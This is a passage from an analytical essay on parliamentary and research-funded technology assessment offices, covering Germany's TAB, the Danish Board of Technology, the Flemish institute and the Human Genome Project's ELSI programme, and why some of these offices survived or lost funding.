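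Such a law would make it harder for a comptroller general to abolish the team quietly. Neither the law nor a separate budget line would guarantee money, since the old Office had both and still lost its funding. GAO's team has so far survived two attempts to cut GAO's budget, which suggests that it helps to belong to a large agency with many defenders. Both times, though, the team depended on the Senate disagreeing with the House.

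The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's companion proposal, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), takes up the 2019 study's idea of a congressional science adviser. The adviser's office would direct members' questions to GAO, the Congressional Research Service or other sources, and do extra research only when a question fell outside their remits. This would cost less than a second assessment office and might help members who do not know whom to ask, but it would be less useful for a research hazard that no member had heard of.

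## The German Bundestag's technology assessment office

The Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, has had a technology assessment office since 1990 but has never employed its staff. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag, usually known as TAB, under a contract that normally lasts five years. A Bundestag committee chooses the subjects and accepts the reports. TAB has lasted 13 years longer than the old US Office did, under chancellors from both main parties.

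### An office under contract

The Christian Democrats, then in opposition, first proposed such an office in 1973. According to TAB's *History of TA in the German Bundestag*, the parties then argued for sixteen years, mostly about who should control it. By 1989 they had three rival plans. The Christian Democrats and the liberal Free Democrats, by then in government, wanted an outside institute to do the studies under the research committee's direction. The Social Democrats wanted a unit of about 15 people inside parliament, and the Greens wanted a foundation led jointly by members and outside experts. The governing parties passed their plan with their own votes.

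The main account of TAB's early years is the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beratungskapazität Technikfolgenabschätzung beim Deutschen Bundestag* (2002), a review by the members who supervised TAB. They write that an outside operator would give TAB access to an established institute's expertise and keep the parties out of its hiring. The operator names the director with the committee's agreement, and the director alone chooses the staff.

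The operator may not tell the director what to write. Grunwald (2026), in *Science Advice to Parliaments*, explains that this rule stops the operator from using TAB to lobby for itself. This is a real danger because the first operator was the Karlsruhe Nuclear Research Centre, and its successor, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, does a good deal of research on nuclear fusion, on which TAB has advised the Bundestag. Armin Grunwald, a philosopher, has led TAB since 2002 and is only its second director, so he knows the office better than almost anyone but also has an interest in presenting it well.

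| Contract | Operator's partners | How the Bundestag decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–1993 | None | Tender for a three-year trial |
| 1993–1998 | None | Parties agreed to make the office permanent |
| 1998–2003 | None | Renewed after good experience with the operator |
| 2003–2008 | A Fraunhofer innovation research institute | Tender, with five bidders invited to present their plans |
| 2008–2013 | The same institute | Renewed |
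| 2013–2018 | An environmental research centre, a futures institute and a technology consultancy | Renewed with new partners |
| 2018–2023 | The futures institute and the consultancy | Tender and unanimous committee vote |
| 2023–2028 | The same two | Tender and unanimous vote |

The same Karlsruhe institute has won every competition to run TAB, so the competitions have changed TAB's partners and methods more than its leadership. The institute must still satisfy the committee every five years.

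TAB is small. In 2002 it had a director, nine other scientists and two secretaries, and the Bundestag gave it €2,045,000 a year, about a tenth of the old US Office's last budget. Half of the money went to running the office and half to reports by outside experts. In 2012 EPTA counted eight scientists at TAB.

### From request to printed report

About every 18 months, the research committee invites the other committees and the party groups to suggest topics. Grunwald reports that recent rounds have produced 40 to 50 requests for about 12 places. Individual members cannot apply, because the Bundestag wants several people to support a study that may take years. Opposition parties can still request studies more easily than under the old American rule, because every party group can apply without going through a committee chair.

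TAB's staff check whether anyone has already done the work, estimate what each study would need, and propose a list of studies. A group of rapporteurs, one from each party group, must then agree on the list. EPTA describes a looser test for the full committee, which depends on whether a third of its members object, but by then the rapporteurs have already agreed unanimously. Grunwald gives a constitutional reason for requiring consensus. In Germany the governing parties hold the majority on every committee, so under ordinary voting they could suppress any question the opposition wanted answered.

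Once the committee has approved a topic, the staff review the literature, interview specialists and commission papers from outside experts (six to twelve per project in 2002). When experts disagree, TAB may commission rival papers on the same question. The staff then write their own report, which ends with policy options. They now have guidelines for using generative AI in this work, according to *TA Focus* (2026), a news column in the technology assessment journal TATuP.

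The rapporteurs follow each study from start to finish, and a committee that requested a study usually appoints some of its own members to do the same. The rapporteurs approve every outside paper, comment on the draft report before it is printed, and recommend whether the committee should accept it. Between 1990 and 2001 they met 88 times and considered more than 300 proposals for outside papers.

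This gives politicians more say over the evidence than they had in the later years of the US Office, whose board had stopped choosing project staff and panellists. The need for consensus prevents one party from filling a study with its favourite experts, but it may let a party block an expert it dislikes. TAB's staff incorporate the rapporteurs' comments into the final text, which helps make a report useful but gives members a chance to soften it. Grunwald insists that acceptance means only that TAB has done what the committee asked, and that political judgement comes afterwards.

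The committee can have a report printed as an official Bundestag paper and sent to other committees for debate. By the end of 2001, it had done this with 25 of TAB's 78 reports. The Bundestag's 2002 review measured how long each stage took.

| Stage | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's decision to final report | 30 months | 10–66 months |
| Final report to printed paper | 5 months | 1–13 months |
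| Printed paper to end of debate | 13 months | 1–28 months |

The averages add up to about four years. The first figure overstates the working time, because the committee often approved topics well before anyone was free to start. Members also caused some of the delay. A study of road traffic took 66 months, partly because they kept changing its outline. TAB has added shorter formats over the past decade, but a process that begins with an 18-month round of requests cannot help a funder who must decide next month whether to support an experiment.

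### The blackout study

TAB's best-known report is about what would happen if a large part of Germany lost electricity for a long time. The staff, who finished the report in 2010, found that many people would probably die after only a few days without power. The Bundestag published the report in 2011.

A long blackout is much worse than a short one because the backups run out. Hospitals have emergency generators, but filling stations need electricity to pump fuel, so the generators stop once their tanks are empty. Water, food deliveries and telephones depend on electricity in similar ways. An expert on any one of these systems might assume the others would keep working, and a small team that reads about all of them is well placed to notice the mistake.

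The study examined consequences, so it helps to estimate L, the size of the disaster in the earlier calculation of expected harm, but not the chance that the disaster happens. That was enough for civil protection agencies, which need to know what to prepare for even when nobody can say how likely it is, but deciding whether to allow a dangerous experiment requires estimates of both.

According to Grunwald, the study led to a critical review of the affected parts of civil protection and to measures that better protect people and infrastructure, though he does not list the measures. Marc Elsberg's 2012 thriller *Blackout* also made the danger familiar to a very large number of readers.

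The subject became much more pressing a decade later, after the pandemic and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In 2023 TAB started a "Resilience Radar", a horizon scan for trends that could endanger essential services. Its first report covered energy, food and transport. By 2026 it had also covered waste, finance and public administration, the last of these in *Infrastruktursystem Staat und Verwaltung* (2026). Because TAB is permanent, it could return to the subject when politicians became interested in it, whereas Congress had only the US Office's old reports when it wanted help after the anthrax attacks of 2001.

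The forecast remains untested. Germany has not had a blackout this large and long, and the one in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 ended in most places within a day.

### Reports on genetic engineering, nanotechnology and bioweapons

TAB's 1998 report on genetic engineering, plant breeding and biodiversity dealt with a possible hazard from a field of research. The staff asked whether genetically engineered crops would reduce the variety of plants and animals, and whether the same techniques could help preserve it. They judged both effects small compared with the damage intensive farming had already done, but they found many gaps in what scientists knew. The options they proposed included more basic research on the effects of engineered plants, better gene banks, and closer cooperation between ministries.

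The report reached the Bundestag's committees in January 1999. Four party groups on the research committee, including the largest government party and the largest opposition party, agreed on a joint statement. The agreement broke down when the agriculture committee turned TAB's options into a detailed list of measures. The Christian Democrats and Free Democrats voted against the list, and the Bundestag passed it in December without their votes. The next year the government said it was carrying out the resolution through a national programme on genetic resources and a research programme on biodiversity.

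Grunwald reports that a later study of nanotechnology led the Bundestag in 2003 to call on the government to fund research into whether nanomaterials could harm people's health. In both cases, parliament responded to uncertainty about a hazard by asking for more research. That is sensible when the danger comes from using a product on a large scale, because scientists can study the product first, but it is riskier when the research itself could cause the harm.

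At the defence committee's request, TAB recently took up that problem in a report on biotechnology and AI, which covers the security risks of research and the spread of biological weapons. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Fachgespräch Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2026) announced a public discussion of the findings in July 2026 between members and outside experts. It is too soon to know whether anyone will change a research programme because of the report. TAB normally publishes its reports online in full, but with this one it must also consider how much detail is safe to publish.

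### What the Bundestag did with the reports

In the 2002 review, the rapporteurs recorded what had happened to the 25 printed reports and traced ten of them through committee and plenary debates. They relied mainly on what members had said about each report, because they considered its intended users the best judges of its value. But the rapporteurs supervised TAB themselves, and their committee had just renewed TAB's contract. The review also had no comparison with decisions that the Bundestag made without TAB's help.

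The Bundestag had finished debating 17 of the 25 reports. Nine of these led to a resolution with some substance, usually a request to the government. Members only took note of the other eight, which included reports on the biological safety of genetic engineering, on genetic testing and on criteria for controlling new weapons technology. These three are among the reports closest in subject to research hazards. They are too few to establish a pattern, but they are no evidence that parliament found such subjects easier to act on.

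The clearest success was a study of SÄNGER, a planned reusable space plane that would take off and land like an aircraft. TAB reported in 1992 that developing a working vehicle made sense only if Germany wanted a much more ambitious space programme. It gave three options for the research, and the committee unanimously chose to study technologies that several designs could use, compare the designs, and do less work specific to SÄNGER. The Bundestag agreed in March 1993. When the rapporteurs followed up nearly four years later, the research ministry replied that it had redirected the programme as the Bundestag wished.

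The timing was ideal because the next phase of the programme had not begun, so parliament could still change it. Germany was also paying for reunification, which gave ministers their own reasons to avoid an expensive spacecraft. Still, the assessment came first, then a vote, then a change to the research programme, and the rapporteurs later checked the result. Few other cases involving assessment offices are as well documented.

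The number of Bundestag resolutions is a poor measure of TAB's influence. A study of new materials led only to a formal note, but its findings had already shaped the government's materials research programme while staff were still writing the study. The opposite happened with a proposed national forum for science and technology. The Bundestag passed a resolution supporting TAB's design, but the ministry wanted industry to contribute, and industry did not commit for the long term. According to the project's manager, companies disliked the plan to openly discuss controversies about technology.

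The Deutscher Bundestag's *Büro für Technikfolgen-Abschätzung beim Deutschen Bundestag* (2025), a chapter of parliament's data handbook, gives more recent figures on which committees handled TAB's reports. Between 1991 and March 2022, the research committee took the lead 39 times and other committees 51 times. TAB therefore has readers well beyond the committee that supervises it, although the figures do not show whether the reports changed anyone's mind.

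Grunwald also says that TAB's study of summer time had influence in Brussels. German Christian Democrats gave the study to the European Parliament, which voted in 2019 to stop changing the clocks, provided national governments could agree on a timetable. But a public consultation by the European Commission had already drawn more than four million replies, most of them in favour of stopping, so the vote probably did not depend on TAB's study.

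### The French office and the European Parliament's panel

France set up a parliamentary office in 1983. According to the office's own description, which Grunwald quotes, parliament had been unable to evaluate the government's decisions on nuclear power, space and cable networks. Deputies and senators lead the office and write its reports themselves, with help from staff and outside scientists.

An author who sits in parliament can turn a report directly into law. Christian Bataille, a Socialist deputy, wrote the French office's 1990 report on highly radioactive waste. The following year, parliament passed a law, still known by his name, that ordered fifteen years of research before any decision on permanent disposal. TAB's staff must rely on a member to take up one of their options. But the French arrangement leaves less distance between assessor and politician. Readers may reasonably wonder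 whether a deputy based a conclusion on the evidence or on a party's programme, and few deputies can judge a technical dispute without help.

The European Parliament's panel, known as STOA, keeps that distance by buying its studies from outside researchers. Its members choose the subjects, and a small group of parliamentary officials manages the contracts. The Karlsruhe institute that runs TAB has led a consortium that does some of this work. The panel can look for new specialists for each subject, and it can treat an unwelcome report as the researchers' own opinion. But when the researchers leave, the panel loses much of what they have learned, and there may be nobody responsible for checking later whether their forecasts were right.

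The French arrangement would be most useful once a research hazard is well understood and needs a law. TAB has an advantage while the evidence is still in dispute, because it has a permanent staff whose jobs do not depend on the next election.

### Why the office has lasted

TAB's five-year contract gives it some protection, since the Bundestag normally sits for four years and a new majority inherits a contract that is already running. But the contract's length cannot explain 36 years of survival, because the Bundestag has had seven chances to let the arrangement lapse without passing a law. TAB's funding also depends on the annual federal budget.

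Grunwald mainly credits consensus, which makes every study a service to the whole Bundestag rather than to one party. The parties' behaviour supports this. The Social Democrats had wanted a different model in 1989, but two decades later, again in opposition, they put forward a motion whose title praised TAB as a successful example and an international model, as the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2011) records. The committee renewed the contract unanimously in 2018 and 2023, when the populist Alternative for Germany had seats in the Bundestag.

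Grunwald goes too far in saying that consensus has spared TAB the party-political failures of the US Office. The US Office's board was also divided equally between the parties, and Congress closed it mainly to set an example of thrift. The more important difference may be that any party group in the Bundestag can request a study, so opposition parties also have a reason to keep TAB.

Low visibility has helped TAB less than might be expected, and Grunwald regards it as a weakness. After each election, 60% to 80% of the relevant committees' members are new, and most have never heard of TAB, so its staff have to win their trust again. Similar unfamiliarity left the US Office with few defenders. TAB has never had to rely on defenders in the same way, because no German majority has campaigned to shrink parliament, and cutting an office that costs about €2 million would give such a majority little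 to boast about.

TAB has also rarely told its sponsor to give up something it wanted. The 2002 review states that TAB's aim is a balanced weighing of opportunities and risks that helps to shape new technology, and "not early warning" of technological risks. Even in the SÄNGER case, TAB offered the government's majority an option it was willing to vote for. This approach has probably spared TAB the kind of enemies that the US Office made over missile defence, although those enemies were not the main reason the US Office closed.

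These explanations are hard to separate with only one office to study. The most likely one is that TAB is cheap, gives every party something, and has not yet faced a majority that would gain by closing it. The current contract ends in August 2028. The Bundestag elected in 2025, in which Alternative for Germany is the second-largest party, is due to decide what follows.

### Whether consensus favours safe subjects

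If every party group must agree to a list of topics, any group can try to exclude a question that might embarrass it. The remaining subjects would then be those that no group minds, such as blackouts. The rapporteurs' own review lends this some support. They wrote that urgent and politically controversial questions were especially difficult to handle, and they wanted to give more priority to proposals that a committee had already agreed with all the party groups. The new German projects that EPTA lists include AI agents, antibiotic resistance and the use of AI to process legal texts, which are important subjects that no party has much reason to fear.

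Defenders can reply that majority voting would be worse, because a government could then exclude any question about its own programmes. The rapporteurs also work by consensus when they approve outside experts and recommend that the committee accept a report, but the committee can accept a report without endorsing its conclusions, and the parties can still disagree about what to do in response, as they did over engineered crops. TAB has also studied subjects that seem controversial, including autonomous weapons, stem cells, climate engineering and nuclear fusion.

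The reply is convincing for broad subjects but less so for individual projects. A party can agree to a study of synthetic biology in general and still object to one that asks whether a particular institute in its own region should stop an experiment. The best test would be to check a list of the rejected requests with the reason for each. TAB has only 12 places for some 45 requests, so about three-quarters must fail, and outsiders cannot tell a topic that a party quietly blocked from one that TAB had no time for.

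## The Danish and Flemish offices that lost their state funding

Two European offices involved the public far more than TAB did. In the autumn of 2011, politicians decided to end the funding of both, with the two decisions coming within about three weeks of each other. The Danish Board of Technology started work in 1986 and was known abroad for participatory assessment, in which lay citizens deliberate and report alongside or instead of experts. The parliament of Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north of Belgium, founded its institute in 2000, and the institute used some of the same methods.

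### How a consensus conference works

The Board's best-known method was the consensus conference. It held more than 20 between 1987 and 2011, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of experiments in public participation. For each one, the Board selected a lay panel by lot. People could refuse the invitation, so a panel was never a true random sample of Danes.

According to *The Danish consensus conference*, an evaluation of the method, a panel has 12 to 16 members, who prepare over two weekends and then question experts, interest groups and policymakers in public. Times Higher Education reported that in a British version in 1994, 16 lay people spent two weekends agreeing on seven questions about plant biotechnology, then debated them with experts for three days before an audience and the press.

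After the questioning, the panel writes its own report. Its members are supposed to agree through discussion, without voting or bargaining. The experts may correct factual mistakes but have no say in the conclusions. The Board then had to pass the results to parliament and the public, a duty that a 1995 law made explicit.

In September 1995 the Danish Board of Technology held a four-day conference in Copenhagen on gene therapy, which treats disease by altering a patient's genes. The Board's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy* states that the panel had to consider whether Denmark should allow the treatment at all.

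A lay panel can judge which benefits would justify a given risk, and for whom. Sclove accused the US Office of hiding value judgements of this kind. The panel cannot estimate how likely an experiment is to go wrong any better than specialists can. It also has to make its judgements in public, so the method suits broad fields of research better than individual experiments whose details are unsafe to publish.

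### Whether the 1987 conference stopped a line of research

The first conference, in 1987, dealt with gene technology in industry and agriculture. Accounts of the Danish model often mention that parliament afterwards declined to fund gene technology in animals under its first national biotechnology programme. The parliamentary papers offer little evidence that the conference caused this decision. If it did, this would be a rare case of an assessment leading a state to forgo a line of research.

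In November 1986 the government proposed spending 500 million kroner over four years on biotechnology in eight fields, including livestock. The proposal, published by Folketinget (the Danish parliament) as *Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om iværksættelse af et bioteknologisk forsknings- og udviklingsprogram* (1986), did not restrict work with animals. Parliament's research committee added a restriction in its report of 7 May, Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til folketingsbeslutning* (1987), which rules out support for the genetic manipulation of humans and higher animals but still allows funding for experiments on animal cells. The report does not mention the conference.

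Parliament approved the programme two weeks later by 103 votes to 6. The transcript, Folketinget's *Anden (sidste) behandling af beslutningsforslag nr. B 44* (1987), contains one reference to the conference. Elisabeth Bruun Olesen of the small Left Socialist party said the Board had "just held" it. If she meant within the previous two weeks, the conference came too late to influence the committee. But she could also have meant a month earlier, so the order of events is unclear from her remark.

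Bruun Olesen's remarks also give little support to the usual account. The Left Socialists had no seat on the committee that wrote the restriction, and they voted against the programme. Bruun Olesen, the conference's only advocate in the chamber, said that the participants had disagreed about gene technology but shared the same doubts, and that a proper public debate should therefore be held before any money was spent. This was much more than parliament agreed to.

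Supporters of the restriction gave other reasons. Jytte Hilden, a Social Democrat, said it came about partly because members had had time to discuss the plan. She described meetings around the country at which the idea of "fantasy animals" terrified audiences. The committee's chairman said nobody now needed to fear that the programme would produce fabulous beasts. An environmental group, NOAH, had written to the committee in March, objecting to cloning livestock and to giving cows growth hormone. Parliament was already wary of the technology. In 1986 it had banned the release of engineered organisms unless the environment minister approved a special case, as The Scientist's *Danes Ban Genetic Release* reports.

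The conference may still have influenced members, who could have heard about its preparation or talked to people involved without this appearing in the papers. Most likely, though, the conference and the restriction both grew out of the same public unease, which had reached members in several ways.

The restriction was also narrower than it is usually described. It applied only to one programme's funding, so companies and researchers with other funding could continue. Members mostly discussed it as a response to moral discomfort and public fear, and nobody in the final debate estimated the harm that engineered animals might do. The restriction is therefore a better precedent for a funder setting an ethical limit than for one acting on a forecast of danger.

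The final version put the Board in charge of 3 million kroner for information and assessment work in 1987, whereas the government had only wanted such work to be coordinated with the Board's. In its notes, the committee promised 6 million in 1988 and more after that.

Later research also suggests a supporting role for lay panels. In *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, Joss (1998) surveyed and interviewed members of the Danish parliament. He concluded that participation helps elected bodies assess technology but does not replace their own assessment, and that it probably works better where civil society is strong and articulate. In *Deliberative innovation to different effect*, Dryzek and Tucker compared conferences on genetically modified food in Denmark, France and the United States, and found that a panel's potential depends heavily on the political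 system. Because Denmark's system actively includes outside groups, even a clear success there would be weak evidence that a lay panel could influence a funder elsewhere.

### How Denmark ended the grant

The 1995 law gave the Board unusual freedom. Its governing body, a chair and ten members, decided what to study, while parliament and the government could only propose subjects. Members of parliament could not sit on the governing body. Unions, employers, local authorities and research councils nominated some of its members, and the research minister appointed the rest. The law also required the Board to favour methods that involved individual citizens directly.

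The Board's grant still came from the yearly budget. On 15 November 2011 the new centre-left government and all the other parties in parliament agreed on how to divide the research reserve, a pool of money for new research. They increased the reserve by 300 million kroner to 986 million for 2012, and paid for this partly by ending the Board's grant. Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), the bill to abolish the Board, puts the grant at 10.5 million kroner (about €1.4 million) in 2011 and the future saving at about 10 million kroner a year. That saving covered about 3% of the increase.

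Morten Østergaard, the research minister, told a parliamentary committee that the closure came from the need to find money for the reserve. In his speech introducing the bill in Folketinget, he said it also aimed to open up the field that the Board had occupied. He did not call the Board's work poor or biased. As in Washington in 1995, the decision had little to do with the office's reports, but the Danish parties were moving the money into research.

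Some of the strongest protests came from abroad. Three days after the deal, EPTA (2011) argued in an open letter to members of the Danish parliament that Denmark would cut itself off from international work in which the Board had a leading role. Members from every party group in the German parliament expressed their "deepest surprise" in the Bundestag's *Statement for the parliamentary hearing on the possible closure*. Vetenskap & Allmänhet, a Swedish association that promotes dialogue between researchers and the public, also supported the Board in *Danish Board of Technology threatened with closure* (2011). These critics were well informed, but most worked in the same field and none had a vote in Denmark.

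The Board lost its grant despite the letters. Folketinget's research committee praised the Board's independence, impartiality and new thinking, but recommended passing the bill unchanged. Every party had already joined the budget deal, so the vote on the bill was close to a formality. Parliament set aside 4.5 million kroner to wind up the Board's work in 2012.

### Life as a foundation

On 20 June 2012 a private non-profit foundation took over the Board's work, keeping its name and its director, Lars Klüver. The committee in Folketinget welcomed this and hoped to cooperate with the foundation, as long as parliament did not have to commit any resources. Østergaard ruled out a fixed state grant, since that would have undone the saving. He also refused the Board's request for a special programme to fund assessments of technology's effects on society, but said that a research council could create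 one if it saw good reason.

The Board had done paid projects for years alongside its grant, so it already had clients and a reputation that could help it win work. EPTA published an account of the foundation's plans in early 2013, which allows a comparison of the two arrangements.

| | State-funded Board | Foundation, as planned in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 10.5 million kroner from the state in 2011, plus paid projects | Expected turnover of about 9 million kroner, all from projects |
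| Subjects | Its governing body decided | Staff look for a subject, partners and money together, or accept a commission |
| Scope | Technology, broadly defined | Also problems in which technology plays a smaller part |
| Clients | Parliament and the public; for paid work, mainly local and regional authorities, agencies and EU bodies | The same paying clients, with charities, groups of organisations and perhaps parliament |
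| Link to parliament | Legal duty to report every year | The research committee was expected to name two members of an advisory body |

The choice of subjects changed most. The old Board could use its grant to study subjects that nobody wanted to pay for. The foundation needs a client first, and few clients will pay to learn that their own plans are dangerous. A university, for example, would rarely commission a public study of whether it should abandon an experiment. The foundation planned to protect its independence with rules that limited paying clients' involvement in projects. Such rules can stop a client from rewriting a conclusion, but they don't help the foundation study questions that no client will fund.

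The foundation has survived the loss of its main source of steady income. It now sells project management, meeting moderation, public participation and policy recommendations. Its projects are grouped under democracy, technology and climate. The Danish Board of Technology's *Partners* lists the European Parliament, the European Commission and Denmark's regions among its partners. Much of this is useful public work, but Denmark no longer has an office with a legal duty to follow new technology and a budget for doing so on its own initiative.

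### The closure in Flanders

The Flemish Institute Society and Technology had four to six researchers, a director and a few support staff. Unlike the Danish law, its founding decree put members of parliament on the board, where they held half of the 16 seats and one of them presided. The institute ran consensus conferences, public forums and technology festivals, and also did conventional studies for parliamentary committees.

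In November 2010 the Bureau, which manages the Flemish parliament's affairs, set up a working group of politicians to review the institute and two other bodies attached to parliament, which dealt with peace research and children's rights. The Green party's representative walked out in May 2011, complaining that the group was prejudiced and had turned too quickly to the idea of closures. EPTA reports that the Bureau decided on 24 October to end the institute's activities by the end of 2012.

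The Bureau's stated reason was the principle that parliament should not finance research and should leave to others whatever they could do better. It suggested that a committee of members and scientists could take over the institute's advisory role, as in Catalonia, but parliament dropped the idea within months.

In July 2012 the Flemish government agreed to move the institute's research to VITO, a technological research organisation that works for clients. Much of the institute's budget moved from parliament to the government, and the staff had the chance to move to VITO. The state saved less than the institute's full cost, so saving money is a poor explanation for the closure. Parliament lost a body that it had partly directed, but the government continued to fund assessment. VITO had closer ties to scientists and companies than the old institute, which could have brought assessors nearer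 to unfinished research. It also develops technology, so its assessors might have to judge colleagues' work.

Delvenne, Charlier and colleagues, in *De- and Re-Institutionalizing Technology Assessment in Contemporary Knowledge-Based Economies*, trace Flemish technology assessment to the socialist and green parties, which had also promoted the parliamentary institute. They argue that assessors often play down such political roots. The Green walkout fits a partisan explanation of the closure, but the socialists belonged to the Flemish governing coalition in 2011, and party loyalty was evidently not strong enough to save the institute.

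### Whether public involvement protected the offices

In theory, citizens who take part in an office's assessments will defend it in a crisis. The US Office had few defenders outside Congress and the scientific world, so it might have been harder to close if it had involved citizens in its assessments.

One weakness in this argument is that few Danes took part in the conferences. If the Board held 25 conferences with 16 people on each panel, it involved 400 citizens over a quarter of a century, in a country of more than five million. Even if all of them had protested in 2011, ministers might not have noticed. More people learned about the conferences through the press, but that alone would not have made them support the Board.

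*On the weakness of strong ties* (Horst 2014) suggests that the Board's success may have contributed to its lack of active public support, because Danes could take debate about science for granted once the Board was an established part of public life. According to Delvenne and colleagues, Horst also argues that many Danes seemed not to know the Board existed, even though specialists abroad admired it. Her explanation would be hard to prove, but it is consistent with the foreign letters.

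The 1995 law also gave the Board a formal, organised constituency, a council of up to 50 representatives from unions, employers, consumer and environmental groups, local authorities and others. But these bodies had their own business with the government, and the Board was a minor concern for most of them. The research councils, which also had seats, could even expect their field to gain from the larger research reserve.

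The opposite argument is that citizen panels antagonize members of parliament. An expert report with several options leaves the decision to politicians. A lay panel that has heard all sides and reached a verdict can seem to speak for the public, which elected members see as their own job, and a member who disagrees with the panel then has to explain why.

This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Neither Danish nor Flemish politicians gave it as a reason, though they were unlikely to admit it. In 1987 the Danish parliament had responded to a public controversy by giving the Board more money. In its account for EPTA, the Board blamed a decade of hostility between left and right, which it said had reduced members' interest in independent assessments. Its best evidence was a sharp fall in requests for parliamentary hearings. Hearings inform members rather than compete with them, so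 the fall suggests indifference to independent advice in general more than rivalry with citizens. But hostility between the blocs cannot be the whole explanation, because left and right agreed to end the grant.

The committee's praise in 2012 also points to indifference. The committee described the Board's work as a distinctive way of communicating research, in dialogue between citizens, experts and decision-makers. A private foundation can communicate research, so members who saw the Board mainly as a communicator had no strong reason to keep paying for it. They might have felt differently about an office whose answers they needed for their own decisions.

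Two closures are too few to show whether public participation makes an office less likely to close. The US Office closed having never used lay panels, while Norway's board of technology, which has used them, still had public money more than a decade after the Danish grant ended. Having politicians on the board does not explain the closures either, since the Danish law excluded members of parliament and the Flemish decree gave them half the seats. Both offices were cheap and respected, but too few of the people who controlled their funding expected to miss them.

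## Ethics and foresight programmes funded from research budgets: the human genome and nanotechnology

The Danish and Flemish offices depended on politicians who could spend the money on something else. Since 1990 some research funders have instead tried having a scientific programme pay for the study of its own consequences. This brings assessors close to the research while scientists are still planning it, which parliamentary offices rarely managed. But it also gives the assessment a sponsor that wants the research to succeed.

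### The Human Genome Project's fixed share

The Human Genome Project mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. Its planners knew that employers and insurers might misuse genetic information, and that eugenics had inspired both forced sterilisation in the United States and the Holocaust. In October 1988 James Watson, who led the project at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced that part of its budget would pay for research on its social effects. The Department of Energy, NIH's main American partner, set aside nothing for such research until Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a hearing in 1989.

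This work took the name ELSI, for ethical, legal and social implications. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) reports that NIH's genome centre first gave it 3% of its budget and raised this to 5% in 1991, while the U.S. Department of Energy gave a steady 3%. In 1993 Congress set NIH's share by law at "not less than 5 percent". The department's *Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues* describes ELSI as the world's largest bioethics programme at the time. The genome centre later became the National Human Genome Research Institute, and NHGRI (2014) quotes the programme's director, Jean McEwen, as saying that ELSI began "almost as an afterthought".

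The figures below cover NIH's part of the programme. The 2023 figure comes from ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024), and the others come from Dolan and colleagues.

| Fiscal year | ELSI budget at NIH |
|---|---|
| 1990 | $1.6 million |
| 2016 | $18.9 million |
| 2018 | $21 million |
| 2021 | $23 million |
| 2023 | $23.5 million |

Supporters of the US Office of Technology Assessment had to secure its funding every year, whereas the ELSI programme's budget rose automatically as genome research grew. In cash terms, the programme's 2023 budget was larger than the Office's in its last year, although prices had roughly doubled in between.

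In its first call for proposals, in 1989, NIH asked applicants to set out policy alternatives with their pros and cons, much as the Office did. The 1990 version listed nine topics, including fairness in insurance and employment, privacy, genetic counselling, reproductive decisions and patents. Almost all concerned what people would do with genetic information. None dealt with laboratory accidents, weapons or whether the sequencing should go ahead. That was reasonable for a project whose most likely harms were social, but it means the programme offers little direct evidence about how to judge a dangerous experiment.

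### What changed in law and practice

The best-documented effects concern insurance. In 1992 an ELSI task force sent recommendations on genetic information to the White House group planning health reform under Hillary Clinton. The reform bill failed, but under a 1996 health insurance law, a genetic prediction of disease in someone who was still healthy did not count as a pre-existing condition. Dolan and colleagues also credit ELSI research with contributing to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which Congress passed in 2008, 18 years after the programme began. The act restricts how health insurers and employers can use genetic information.

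ELSI findings reached the Supreme Court less directly, through a government advisory committee's report that became part of the evidence in a case against the company Myriad Genetics. The court ruled in 2013 that nobody can patent naturally occurring human DNA, although such patents had usually been allowed until then.

Dolan and Cho worked at a centre that the ELSI programme funds, so they have an interest in its reputation, but their claim about these laws is fairly cautious. They call the research an "upstream contributor". Many other people campaigned against genetic discrimination, and Congress might have acted without the programme. The programme's influence on scientific practice is easier to believe, because NIH both paid for the ethics research and set rules for genome researchers. As examples, Dolan and colleagues list better consent forms, policies for sharing genomic data, and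 advice on whether to tell participants their individual results.

### Productive scholars, little policy

ELSI researchers have produced thousands of articles, books and other works. Critics have complained since the early 1990s that the programme had no reliable way to turn this work into policy. A House committee reported in 1992 that the programme mainly supported academic research, and proposed using some of its money for an advisory commission. In 2005 the programme's advisers wrote that the law prevented a grants programme inside the government from effectively presenting policy recommendations on the full range of problems that the genome project raised.

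For its first few years the programme had a working group of outside experts that was close to a commission. The group guided the grants, ran task forces and prepared policy options. In early 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed the group's plan for a book on behavioural genetics. Its chair, the lawyer Lori Andrews, resigned and accused the genome centre of interfering with the group's budget and public positions. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions, but said its autonomy had to be limited because it was not a free-standing commission. Troy Duster, the sociologist who temporarily replaced Andrews, wanted the group to be independent and asked why the split between sequencing and social consequences should be 95 to 5 instead of "50:50".

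Collins and a colleague at the Department of Energy then commissioned an outside review. The reviewers found the group's mandate too broad for any single body and recommended moving policy work to a committee under the health secretary. The remaining members resigned, and by 1997 the group no longer existed. Dolan and colleagues leave readers to decide whether Collins had set out to remove an independent critic. They point out that other advisory committees took over much of the policy work, though few were truly independent of NIH. The sponsor could veto a project it disliked and start the process that ended the group.

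Andrews later gave a harsher account of the programme's origins, reporting that Watson told a meeting he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". The remark is second-hand and may have been a joke, and the later changes in law suggest that any such plan failed. Some bioethicists had a subtler worry, that the grants would make their colleagues indebted to the project or steer them towards studying its applications instead of the project itself. The nine topics of 1990 fit the concern about a focus on applications.

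Dolan and colleagues suggest that the ELSI programme either stop asking academics for policy products or train and support a smaller set of people to make them. They would not require every grant to influence policy, and they think that agencies outside NIH should make national science policy. This is sensible, but the programme's influence on policy would then depend on whether other agencies were willing to read its work.

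### Real-time technology assessment

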